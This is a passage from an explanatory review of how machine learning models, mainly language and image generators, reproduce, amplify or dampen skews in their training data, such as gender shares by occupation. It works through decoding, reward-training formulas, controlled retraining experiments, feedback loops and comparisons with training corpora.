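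Erasing unlikely words can't explain their most striking example, in which LLaDA gave a female manager a probability of 66% but its default sampler wrote one in only 21% of stories. Erasure favours the likelier option, which here was a woman. Che and colleagues trace such shifts to the order in which the model fills in blanks. Starting with the blanks it is most confident about produces a context that leans male before the first pronoun appears. On prompts for which the model's own probabilities were close to even, they finished half-written stories in the same random order. Men were 69% of the protagonists in stories begun with the most confident blanks and 49% in those begun at random. The skew also grew with speed, as men's share on similar prompts rose from 55% when LLaDA filled one blank per step to 80% when it filled four.

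These results show amplification of the model's own probabilities, which may already differ from the training data, and they come from fairly small diffusion models. For comparison, Che and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right. Always choosing the most likely token raised the share of women among its protagonists only from 78.6% to 81.7%. But that figure pools all the occupations, so increases in some may have hidden decreases in others.

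### Too little capacity or too little data

A model with limited capacity relies on the features that are easiest to detect, as when a classifier labels anyone cooking in a hairnet as a woman. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* found that amplification in image classifiers varies greatly with model size.

It's less clear that this carries over to text generation. The classifier exaggerates because it has to give one answer per image. A language model that used no information except the word "engineer" would give "his" a probability of 70%, the same as in the corpus, and sampling would reproduce that rate. Limited capacity can still distort rates by averaging them across occupations. If a model can't distinguish a rare occupation that is 60% female from engineering, it will give both roughly engineering's female share of 30%, turning the rare occupation's female majority into a minority.

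Rare events are also hard to learn. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) measured this difficulty in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as an artificial language in which they could calculate any sentence's probability. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

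The new models gave the test sentences too little probability. Some of this error is unavoidable, since any model that differs from the true language will, on average, give that language's sentences too low a log probability. But the error also grew as sentences became rarer. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but the improvement levelled off.

The probability missing from rare sentences went to garbled ones, which LeBrun and colleagues made by randomly swapping, deleting, inserting and replacing tokens. They didn't find that the models overestimated common sentences, but common sentences could still be amplified relative to rare ones by losing less probability. The result doesn't show whether a model would raise or lower women's share of engineers, because the "rare events" in the study were whole sentences and that share is a sum over a huge number of sentences.

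Scarce data can also make output more one-sided through chance alone. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly fits small models to synthetic languages with known probabilities, then splits the change in diversity into variation between fits, squared systematic error, and a term for how that error aligns with the true distribution. Only the last term can increase diversity.

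Random variation between fitted models can make each one more skewed than the data, even when the models are right on average. Suppose an occupation is split evenly between men and women in the data, and half of the fitted models put men's share at 60% while the other half put it at 40%. The average is 50%, as in the data, but every model has a 60/40 split.

### A theory of unequal errors

*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) gives the most precise mathematical account of how a model's size and training time affect bias. However, it uses "amplification" to mean a widening gap in prediction error between groups rather than a change in base rates.

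Subramonian and colleagues represent each person by a long list of numerical features, drawn from a bell curve, and an outcome equal to a weighted sum of the features plus noise. Two groups can differ in size, in how much their features vary, in the weights and in the amount of noise. The model is a ridge regression, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty on large weights. To vary the model's size, they pass the features through a random projection, which makes the regression behave like a very simple neural network. They let the numbers of examples, features and parameters grow without limit while keeping the ratios between them fixed.

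They then compare one model trained on both groups with two models trained on one group each:

amplification = (gap in error between groups, joint model) / (gap in error between groups, separate models)

If the separate models have errors of 1.0 and 1.2, the gap between them is 0.2. If the joint model has errors of 1.0 and 1.5, its gap is 0.5. The ratio of the joint gap to the separate gap is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

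The main theorem gives a formula for each group's expected error as the sum of a bias term and a variance term, which a computer can evaluate after solving a set of equations. It predicts amplification even when the groups are equally large and no feature is misleading. In one set of calculations, joint models with more parameters than training examples generally widened the gap, while those with fewer generally narrowed it. The widening increased with training time until it levelled off. When the number of parameters was close to the number of examples, the gap narrowed early in training and then widened, so there may be an optimal time to stop.

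Joint training can also reduce differences in error between groups. Subramonian and colleagues trained a network on red and green handwritten digits after giving wrong labels to 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. Networks trained separately on each colour had very different error rates. The joint network did about equally well on both colours, because it also learned to classify green digits from the cleaner red labels.

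The theory matched simulations closely, but it covers only linear models with roughly bell-shaped data. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that some mechanisms could differ in nonlinear networks. Their ratio also can't be applied directly to the engineer example. A model could make exactly 30% of its engineers women and still make more mistakes about them than about the men, or make only 10% women and describe them just as accurately as the men.

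### What rewards do to a rate

Post-training often begins with more cross-entropy training, this time on example answers. The loss is still lowest when the model matches its training data, so the model now moves towards the rates in the examples. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, for a simplified model made of overlapping bell curves, that training this way on only some types of output ends with the model giving zero weight to the others.

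Reinforcement learning usually comes next. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, π(y) the probability under the new model, and R(y) the reward. A standard objective is to maximize:

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, which acts as a penalty for drifting away, and β sets its weight. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution step by step. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

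R(y) − β(ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every answer, this rearranges to:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

If the starting model matches its data, the best new model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability in the data times exp(reward / β), where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. The odds of a higher-reward answer over a lower-reward one therefore grow by a factor of exp(reward gap / β). Suppose stories about male engineers get a reward 0.1 higher than stories about female engineers, and β is 0.1. The odds then grow by a factor of about 2.7, from 7 to 3 to about 6.3 to 1, and men's share of the stories rises from 70% to 86%.

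| β | Men's stories earn 0.1 more | Equal rewards | Women's stories earn 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% men | 70% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 70% | 46% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 70% | 24% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 70% | almost 0% |

The same mechanism can therefore amplify, reflect, dampen or reverse a pattern in the data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes lost diversity to annotators who systematically prefer familiar, typical text, a preference that would tend to favour stereotypes. Annotators who dislike stereotypes would have the opposite effect.

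Men's share can rise above 70% even when stories about men and women earn the same average reward, because the exponential gives extra weight to the best-scoring stories. Suppose every story about a woman earns the average reward, while half of those about men earn 0.1 more and half earn 0.1 less. With β at 0.1, men's share rises to 78%.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the best model under the KL-regularized objective commonly has little diversity. If so, a better training algorithm would only reach that narrow solution more reliably. With the KL penalty's weight, β, at 0.001, which they describe as a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training.

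*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse, which sounds like the opposite result. But it proves only that an answer's probability stays above zero if the starting model gave it some chance. Both results follow from the same formula, and an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice.

GX-Chen and colleagues' other complaint concerns equal rewards, which are standard in mathematics, where every correct answer earns 1. Correct answers then keep the odds they had relative to each other in the starting model, and no value of β helps a rare one catch up. This is a defect if the goal is varied solutions, but it counts as reflection if the goal is for the model to match its data.

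In their experiment, they rewarded a small language model equally for writing "1" or "2". Across a range of β values, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing a single answer, usually "1", which the starting model already favoured. But the formula predicts that the model would keep its original odds of writing each answer. Unless those odds were already extreme, the training process must have added to the collapse, perhaps because an answer that happens to come up more often early on is also reinforced more often.

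*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, and says the KL penalty counteracts this but has to be tuned carefully. Its remedy divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good but rare answers until all good answers are equally likely. With this change, the model wrote "1" and "2" about equally often in many runs. Neither remedy restores the rates in the data. If stories about men and women were equally good, both remedies would produce an even split, whatever the split in the data.

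Measured losses of diversity after post-training fit the general picture. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) cites these losses alongside this theory. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the failure to the model's probabilities themselves, before any decoding rule applies.

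### Classifiers that reflect their data anyway

Some models match their data even where the reasoning so far predicts exaggeration. Nakkiran and Bansal trained a network to sort small pictures into animals and objects, after deliberately labelling 30% of the cats in the training data as objects. The most accurate policy would be to call every cat an animal, which would exaggerate the 70% in the data to 100%. But once the network had been trained to fit every training label, it called roughly 30% of new cats objects, while largely classifying other animals correctly. It gave one fixed answer per picture, but taken together its answers resembled random draws at the rate in the data.

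Nakkiran and Bansal call this distributional generalization. They conjecture that if a type of model could learn to recognize a feature, such as being a cat, then among cases with that feature it will output each label about as often as the label appears in the training data. The rates can match even when the model often mislabels individual cases. AlexNet, an early image classifier, often confused breeds of dog, but it labelled 20.9% of dogs as terriers when 22.4% were terriers. In another test, classifiers with error rates from 9% to 41% all assigned ten categories in roughly the same proportions as in the training data.

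The simplest case, a nearest-neighbour classifier, suggests why. It gives a new picture the label of the most similar training picture. If 30% of the training cats have the wrong label, about 30% of new cat pictures will be closest to one of those and get its wrong label. Nakkiran and Bansal proved the conjecture for this classifier under mild conditions, but they have only experimental evidence for neural networks.

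The conjecture applies to single models that fit their training labels perfectly. It failed for a network that stopped training before it had learned the wrong labels, and for a weaker network that couldn't tell cats from dogs. It also failed for ensembles, in which several models vote, because voting picks the most common label. Likewise, if a developer sampled three stories from a language model and kept the majority gender, 70% men would become 78%.

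Language models generally fall outside these conditions. The same words can have different continuations in different documents, so no model can predict all of its training text without error. The case for reflection in a base model therefore rests on cross-entropy and on sampling at T = 1. Nakkiran and Bansal do suggest a weaker rule, that models which don't fit their data perfectly behave on new cases much as they do on their training cases. If that held for language models, any exaggeration in generated text should also appear in a model's predictions on its training text.

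### The size of each effect

These mechanisms also interact. If rewards raise men's share from 70% to 86%, decoding at T = 0.5 raises it further to 98%. If a reward gap of the same size favours women, men's share falls to 46%, and decoding at the same temperature lowers it to 42%. A model trained on a corpus with 70% male engineers can therefore produce nearly all men or a small majority of women, depending only on which gender a 0.1 gap in reward favours.

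A developer can look up the temperature and β, but has to measure the reward gap between otherwise identical stories about men and women for each reward model and each occupation. The developer also has to measure the error left over from pretraining, which theory can't predict because the loss barely changes when a rate is several points off. A skew in an assistant's stories could come from any of these sources, and the final percentage alone isn't enough to separate them.

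## Experiments that control the training data

Some researchers set the skew of the training data themselves before training a model, to find out how much of the model's skew comes from its corpus. If they keep everything else the same, a consistent change in the output must come from the data. Comparing finished models can't establish this, because their corpora differ in many ways at once.

Training models repeatedly is expensive, so these experiments mostly use small ones. Some also replace gender with an artificial group, which is easier to control.

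### Inverted pictures as a group

Melissa Hall and colleagues at Meta AI ran the most thorough of these experiments, on image classifiers, in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They used three public collections of small pictures: Fashion MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (both animals and objects). In each experiment they randomly labeled half of the categories positive and the rest negative, then trained a network to tell which half a picture came from. Because any one split might be unusually easy or hard, they averaged the results over 20 splits.

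To create two groups, they inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative, and left the rest alone. Inversion has nothing to do with what a picture shows, so the only link between group and label was the one the researchers put there. They set its strength with a number, ε, between 0 and 0.5:

share of positive pictures inverted = 0.5 − ε

share of negative pictures inverted = 0.5 + ε

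At ε = 0, inversion is unrelated to the label. At ε = 0.5, every negative picture is inverted and no positive one is, so the label can be determined from inversion alone. At ε = 0.3, 80% of the normal pictures are positive and 80% of the inverted ones are negative.

Hall and colleagues scored the networks with the group-to-label version of directional bias amplification. At ε = 0.3, a network that classified every picture correctly would score zero. A network that classified pictures only by whether they were inverted would label all the normal pictures positive, raising the share labeled positive from 80% to 100%, and would score 0.2.

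The networks did not amplify when the data had no skew, but they consistently did at intermediate skews. On Fashion MNIST, amplification generally grew with the skew until the data was close to fully skewed, when there was little left to exaggerate. On CIFAR-100, it peaked at a lower skew, and at ε = 0.5 the networks slightly dampened the skew. The likely reason is that inversion is harder to detect in CIFAR-100 images. A network trained only to detect it was right 96% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 100% on Fashion MNIST. At ε = 0.5, inversion and label match perfectly, so any mistake about inversion can only weaken the link between them.

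### Capacity, data and training time

Hall and colleagues then varied the capacity of the CIFAR-100 networks by changing the number of layers (from 8 to 110), the width of the layers, or the weight decay, a penalty on large weights that limits how closely a network can fit its data. With each method, amplification was high in the lowest-capacity networks, fell to a minimum as capacity rose, and then increased again.

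They suggest a different cause for each side of the V. A weak network can't learn to recognise the content of the pictures, so it relies on inversion instead. A strong network can recognise both content and inversion, and it can use inversion to become more confident in its answers, which lowers its training loss.

The most accurate networks amplified more than some less accurate ones. Accuracy kept rising with depth and width, even where amplification was rising too. For weight decay, accuracy peaked at 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, while amplification was lowest at 5.2 × 10⁻⁴. A developer who chose weight decay by accuracy alone would therefore accept more amplification than necessary.

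Accuracy rose steadily with more training data. Amplification was low in networks trained on a very small part of CIFAR-100, rose with somewhat more data, and then fell as more was added. Hall and colleagues think the networks with the least data picked up accidental patterns and missed the real skew. A network can't exaggerate a skew it hasn't learned, so a low amplification score can be a sign of a bad model.

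Overconfidence did not reliably predict amplification. Amplification rose with overconfidence in strong networks but fell as overconfidence rose in weak ones. As the training set shrank, the networks kept getting more overconfident, while amplification first rose and then fell.

Amplification depended heavily on the amount of training. At ε = 0.3, it was strongest early on, because the networks quickly became accurate on pictures whose group matched the usual label, such as normal positive pictures, but were slow to learn the exceptions. Amplification then declined as they learned to use the content, apart from small increases whenever the researchers lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network). Stopping training early to save money could therefore leave a model more skewed than its data.

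### When the group is easier to see than the label

Inversion is much easier to recognise than the difference between two random sets of objects. To test whether this difference in difficulty explained the early amplification, Hall and colleagues swapped the two roles, so that the networks had to predict whether a picture was inverted and its content determined the group. The networks dampened the skew early in training, but most of this effect disappeared later.

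In another experiment, they overlaid two CIFAR-10 pictures, one determining the label and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. When the group picture was faint, the networks dampened the skew. The score began to climb once the group picture was more visible than the label picture, and became positive when the group picture dominated.

This could explain some of the results on real photographs. If a network can classify people's gender more easily than whether they are cooking, it will tend to exaggerate the link between women and cooking. It is hard to check whether a real dataset meets this condition, because a developer would have to build a model that predicts people's gender, which many developers want to avoid.

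Inversion is also a very simple way to define groups. It changes the whole picture, an image is either inverted or not, and inversion has no real connection with the label. Gender in text appears through names, pronouns and context, and it may be linked to other things that differ between jobs. Hall and colleagues tested only two labels and two groups, and they caution that language modelling needs its own experiments. Story writing is even less like the task they tested, because it has no correct labels.

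### Changing the pronouns in a corpus

Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers published the training text, its order, and copies of each model saved throughout training. Researchers can start from a saved copy, edit the text that comes next, and repeat the rest of the training.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) resumed training from the point where 7% remained (21 billion tokens), after replacing the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones. They tested the retrained models on WinoBias, where a model chooses a pronoun for a person with a given occupation, and on CrowS-Pairs, where it assigns probabilities to two nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other.

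The researchers retrained models of four sizes, with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Stereotyped choices fell on both tests at every size, and the effect was larger in the larger models. On WinoBias, the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. Retraining the 1.4-billion-parameter model on edited text for the last 21% of training also reduced its bias. General language ability barely changed.

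Among the original models, larger ones were less stereotyped on WinoBias but more stereotyped on CrowS-Pairs. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models are less stereotyped on WinoBias because they learn more complex relationships between jobs and pronouns, and more stereotyped on CrowS-Pairs because they absorb the biases of their corpus more firmly. Both explanations may be true, but together they could fit almost any trend.

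The edit made "she" more common next to nurses as well as engineers. An average over all occupations can't show whether the edit weakened the link between jobs and gender or only shifted the model towards "she" in general.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower edit to the training text of OLMo 2, another open model family. They changed pronouns only in documents that mentioned an occupation for which the model had shown a gender bias. One version changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones for stereotypically male jobs, and another did the opposite for stereotypically female jobs. Both versions reduced the bias in models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, so the effect doesn't depend on adding feminine pronouns. But within each version, all the edits went in one direction, so a general shift toward one gender may account for part of the effect.

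Here the smaller model changed more, the opposite of the Pythia result. But the 1-billion-parameter model trained on edited text for 500 steps and the 7-billion model for only 150, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. Nadkarni and colleagues ran each version three times because even exact repeats of the training gave slightly different models.

They also ran a related test on facts. To stop a model from learning that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they removed recent training documents that mentioned both names. Accuracy on such facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what always guessing the most common answer would score. A model therefore learns from more than the documents in which two terms appear together, and a researcher who counts only those documents to estimate "the rate in the corpus" will miss the rest.

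These edits show that the training text causes at least part of the skew in a language model. Neither team compared the models' pronoun rates with the rates in the edited text, so the results don't show whether the models amplify the skew.

### The same data in different models

A researcher can also keep the data fixed and change the model. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares two kinds of language model trained on the same text. Encoders learn to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, while decoders learn to predict the next word. In sentences about people's jobs, encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than decoders did. Both often chose masculine pronouns, decoders slightly more so. The difference can't come from the corpus, but it may come from the training task or from the test, since the encoders filled in a blank and the decoders compared whole sentences.

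Kabir, Tahsin and Ananiadou (2025), in *From n-gram to Attention*, varied both the data and the model. An n-gram model, the older type, counts how often each word follows the few words before it. A transformer, the design behind current language models, learns which earlier words to take into account. The researchers trained 81 n-gram models and 162 small transformers, each on about 1.5 million Wikipedia sentences plus none, a third or all of 1,000 stereotyped sentences. They measured how often each model preferred the more stereotyped sentence in the pairs from CrowS-Pairs, where a rate of 50% is neutral.

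The n-gram results depended mostly on the choice of smoothing, the rule these models use for word sequences that never appeared in the data. With the simplest rule, models that used six-word sequences gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability only 26% of the time. With a better rule, called Kneser-Ney, the figure was 49%. Adding the stereotyped sentences to the training data changed either figure by less than one percentage point. The 26% is probably due more to how the simple rule handles rare sequences than to any anti-stereotyped content in Wikipedia.

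Kabir and colleagues describe transformers as more robust, because the number of layers and attention heads (the parts that select earlier words) made no consistent difference. But the transformers did respond to the data. Averaged over the configurations with standard attention, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose from 42% with no added sentences to 48% with a third of them, and stayed at 48% with all of them. With sparser attention, it rose from 47% to 49% and then 51%. The effect is surprisingly large, since the added sentences were less than 0.1% of the text, but it is uncertain, because scores for a single configuration often varied by several points between editions of Wikipedia.

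### Training on a model's own output

AI models are increasingly trained on text and images made by earlier models, so a skew could grow from one generation to the next. Whether it grows depends on how closely each model reproduces its data.

Suppose that 70% of the engineers in a corpus are men, and that each model after the first learns only from stories written by the previous one. A model that samples faithfully writes about men 70% of the time on average, so its successor starts from the same figure, apart from drift due to chance. If each model learns from just 1,000 stories, its rate will typically be off by about 1.4 points, and after 20 generations the error will typically be about 6.5 points. Upward and downward errors are equally likely, so the average over many chains stays at 70%. But a single chain that runs long enough without new data will end up with only men or only women.

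An exaggeration pushes in the same direction every time. Suppose each model multiplies the odds of a man by 1.1, which raises 70% to 72%. Few audits would notice a difference that small, but it compounds:

| Generation | Faithful sampling (average) | Exaggeration, no new human text | Exaggeration, 20% new human text | Exaggeration, 50% new human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
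| 5 | 70% | 79.0% | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| 10 | 70% | 85.8% | 77.8% | 73.8% |
| 20 | 70% | 94.0% | 78.3% | 73.8% |

New human text, in which 70% of engineers are still men, stops the growth. Taori and Hashimoto prove a general version of this in *Data Feedback Loops*. Suppose each round adds m human-made examples and k examples labelled by the latest model, and no model exceeds the skew of its own training data by more than δ. The total amplification then never exceeds:

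δ × (m + k) / m

The formula above follows from a simplified argument. Let s = k / (m + k) be the model-made share of the new data. The first model adds an error of up to δ. A share s of that error enters the next training set, and the next model adds up to δ again. The total error is at most δ(1 + s + s² + …) = δ / (1 − s). This limit is 2δ if half of the new data is human and 5δ if a fifth is. With no human data, s is 1 and the sum has no limit. In the example, δ is about 2 points, so the limits are roughly 4 and 10 points, and the table's figures level off at 3.8 and 8.3 points above the original.

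### Stable and unstable loops

Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on three tasks. In one, half of the pictures in the data were dogs, and over 90 rounds a classifier labelled new pictures to train its successors. The share of pictures it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the classifier supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Taken together, the classifier's answers resembled random draws from the training labels, so its initial error was small.

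The loop was much less stable for the imSitu photographs of people's activities. In activities where 60% to 80% of the people were women, about 70% overall, the first model labelled 90% of the people as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and 95% when they supplied half. In activities with a male majority, the share labelled as men also rose. The theory gives no useful limit here, because five times the initial error of 20 points is 100 points.

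In the last task, a small language model, GPT-2, completed sentences from the web, and its completions made up 80% of the new training data. The researchers compared top-p sampling with beam search, a decoding rule that looks for the most likely overall continuation. They counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which was more than the theoretical limit.

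Toxic language, by contrast, fell from about 23% of the original text to 14.5% of the first models' output. That figure didn't change with sampling but dropped to 11.5% with beam search.

Taori and Hashimoto also stabilised beam search by training the model five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its data. They hoped this would make it behave like a sampler. The number of quotation marks at the end fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the model became much worse at predicting new text. Its perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose from 32 to 599.

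### Fairness collapse

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested a loop with real gender and occupation data. They took 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each of 28 professions, and trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on them. They then continued in one of three ways:

- The human-only regime kept training the model on the same biographies.
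- The iterative regime had the latest model write new biographies, then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on them.
- The recursive regime had the model write new biographies and then trained that same model on them.

The model wrote its biographies either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a human-written one or by writing a whole biography after seeing three human-written examples.

The researchers measured bias by giving each model a human biography and two professions, such as nurse and physician, and checking whether it chose the right one. For each profession, they calculated the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, then combined these differences into one gap. The gap was 13.2 points after the first round of training on human text.

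| Regime | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only (four further rounds) | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Iterative, continuing human openings | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Iterative, from three examples | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Recursive, continuing human openings | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Recursive, from three examples | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |

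Every regime with model-written text had a larger gap than human-only training. The gap didn't grow steadily, and most of the increase often came in the first round. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that the recursive regime was more harmful than the iterative one, but this holds for only one way of writing the biographies. With three examples, the gap peaked higher under the iterative regime.

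The fall to 13.5 in the last row reflects a decline in the model's overall ability rather than a recovery, because a model that guesses does equally badly on men and women. By then, its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, and its score on a general knowledge test had fallen to about chance.

The researchers' main claim is that the gap widens before the model visibly deteriorates. The first recursive round with human openings supports this, since the gap rose by 2.7 points while the general knowledge score fell by only 0.2. Later rounds are harder to interpret because the score fell from 42 to 32 over five recursive rounds but also fell to 35 with human text alone. Much of the loss therefore probably came from training repeatedly on a small corpus.

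The combined gap also hides large differences between professions. In the recursive regime with human openings, the model started out 9 points less accurate on male nurses than on female nurses and ended up 43 points less accurate. For interior designers, the gap in women's favour widened from 30 points to 49 and then shrank to 21.

This experiment, like the theory of unequal errors, measures differences in accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model wrote about more female nurses. The human openings used in one of the two methods would also have made that hard to test, because an opening that begins with "She" sets the person's gender before the model writes anything.

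### Loops that pass through people

People can also pass a skew from one model to the next. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot asked participants whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average. Participants chose "sad" slightly too often, for 53% of the sets. A neural network trained on their answers chose "sad" for 65%.

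The participants' answers were inconsistent as well as biased, so a network that picks the more likely answer for each set will tend to exaggerate the bias. A network trained on the correct answers didn't show the same bias.

New participants then gave their judgement, saw the biased network's answer and could change their minds. Over time, their first answers shifted from about 50% "sad" to 56%. The effect was stronger than when people saw other people's answers. A later model trained on these participants' answers would start from a larger bias than the first one did.

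Another of their experiments used Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose pictures of financial managers mostly showed white men. Participants had to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from a group of faces. They chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing such pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. Like the image search study by Kay and colleagues, this shows that a model's skew can influence people's beliefs, but it does not show how long the influence lasts outside a laboratory.

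### From small models to deployed assistants

The language models in the retraining experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, and Proskurina and colleagues warn that much larger ones may respond differently to their own output. Biderman and colleagues tested their edited models at the end of pretraining, and Nadkarni and colleagues tested theirs at a much earlier stage, but a deployed assistant has also been through post-training. Later training could remove or reverse the effect of an edit.

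The feedback experiments also hold constant some things that vary in practice. Taori and Hashimoto assume that human-made examples keep arriving with their original skew, but Glickman and Sharot's participants changed their judgements after using a biased model. If people's writing changes in the same way, new human text will do less to stop the skew from growing. Developers can also filter model-written text or choose the mix of people in it, and none of these experiments included either step. A forecast for deployed systems would need the share of model-written text in future corpora and the size of each model's exaggeration, which small experiments can't provide.

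## Comparing outputs with the training corpus itself

Researchers need access to both a full-sized model and its training data to compare the two, and most developers keep their training data private. Models with open training data include the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on pictures from LAION, and the language models OLMo and Pythia. Even with an open corpus, researchers have to decide which part of it to compare with the model's outputs for a given prompt, and that choice can account for most of the amplification they measure.

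### Captions and prompts

In the clearest example, Seshadri and colleagues tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, both trained on image-caption pairs from the 2.3 billion in the English part of LAION. For each of 62 occupations, they drew 500 random training examples whose captions mentioned the job. They then generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer" and "A photo of an engineer at work". An automatic classifier labelled the people in both sets as men or women, and the researchers dropped images that had an uncertain label or didn't show exactly one face.

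On average, the generated images were 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training images. For example, women were 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the generated images.

However, none of the four prompts mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. When the caption of an engineer's picture gave the person's gender, 40% of the engineers were women. When the caption, like the prompts, didn't mention gender, only 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images.

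The two kinds of caption differ because people tend to mention what they find unusual, which Gordon and Van Durme called reporting bias. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics in the training images but only 30% of the male ones. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of mechanics, 20 of which show women. At these rates, captions will give the gender of about 14 of the women and 24 of the men. That leaves 6 women and 56 men whose captions just say "mechanic", so women are only about 10% of this group. A model that learned this perfectly would draw women about 10% of the time when asked for a mechanic, and a researcher who compared its output with all 100 pictures would report about ten percentage points of amplification.

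Captions also use job titles in different senses. Many captions with the word "president" described the heads of companies and associations, but the model mostly drew national leaders, often American ones. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a text-similarity model to find the 500 captions closest to each prompt, and repeated the comparison using those captions.

| Training images compared with the output | Amplification, version 1.4 | Amplification, version 1.5 |
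|---|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the job | 12.57 points | 12.07 points |
| Only those without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar captions, without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The two corrections together remove about two thirds of the apparent amplification. In version 1.4, the remaining amplification varies by prompt, from 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" (not statistically different from zero) to 8.72 for "a portrait photo of". The prompt can also change which gender appears more often. A "portrait photo" of an attorney usually showed a man, while an image of an attorney "at work" more often showed a woman.

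Finally, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts and generated ten images from each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. This result is partly trivial, because some captions specify gender, as in "female mechanic", and the model followed them 98% of the time. Captions without gender words are a better test, and their average amplification was 2.05 points. Both figures were statistically different from zero, so a little amplification remained even in the most favourable case.

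Stable Diffusion may not simply reflect LAION. The averages don't show the cases where the skew in the outputs runs opposite to the skew in the training data. Some of the skew may also come from outside LAION, because the model processes prompts with a component of CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text and whose training data isn't public.

The corrected figures are also more useful to developers than to users. Someone who asks for pictures of engineers still gets 10% women from a model trained on pictures with 25%. The correction shows where that gap comes from and suggests a remedy. Seshadri and colleagues propose rewriting training captions to look more like real prompts. If every caption in the example just said "mechanic", the rate for that wording would be 20%.

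### Counting words in a text corpus

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, made a similar comparison for text. They used OLMo 7B, an early model in the OLMo family, and Dolma, the three-trillion-token corpus from which its training text came. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the male and female words that appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 85%.

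They then generated text with three versions of the model: the base model, one trained on example answers ("SFT", for supervised fine-tuning), and one further trained on preferences between answers ("Instruct"). They used 23 prompts per occupation and four decoding settings, with 50 responses for each combination, and collected over 3 million responses. They kept only responses whose gendered words all belonged to the same gender.

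Thaler and colleagues measure amplification as the signed mean difference from the corpus, so any rise in women's share counts as amplification. But nearly nine in ten of these occupations lean male in the corpus, so a rise usually weakens or reverses the existing skew. The base model scores −8.5, which counts as "de-amplification" under this formula, although they describe it as amplifying gender bias.

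They also report how far women's share was from 50%, averaged over the occupations, which makes it possible to restate the results:

| | Dolma | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in women's share | – | −8.5 points | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Average distance from an even split | 25 points | 35 | 21 | 25 |

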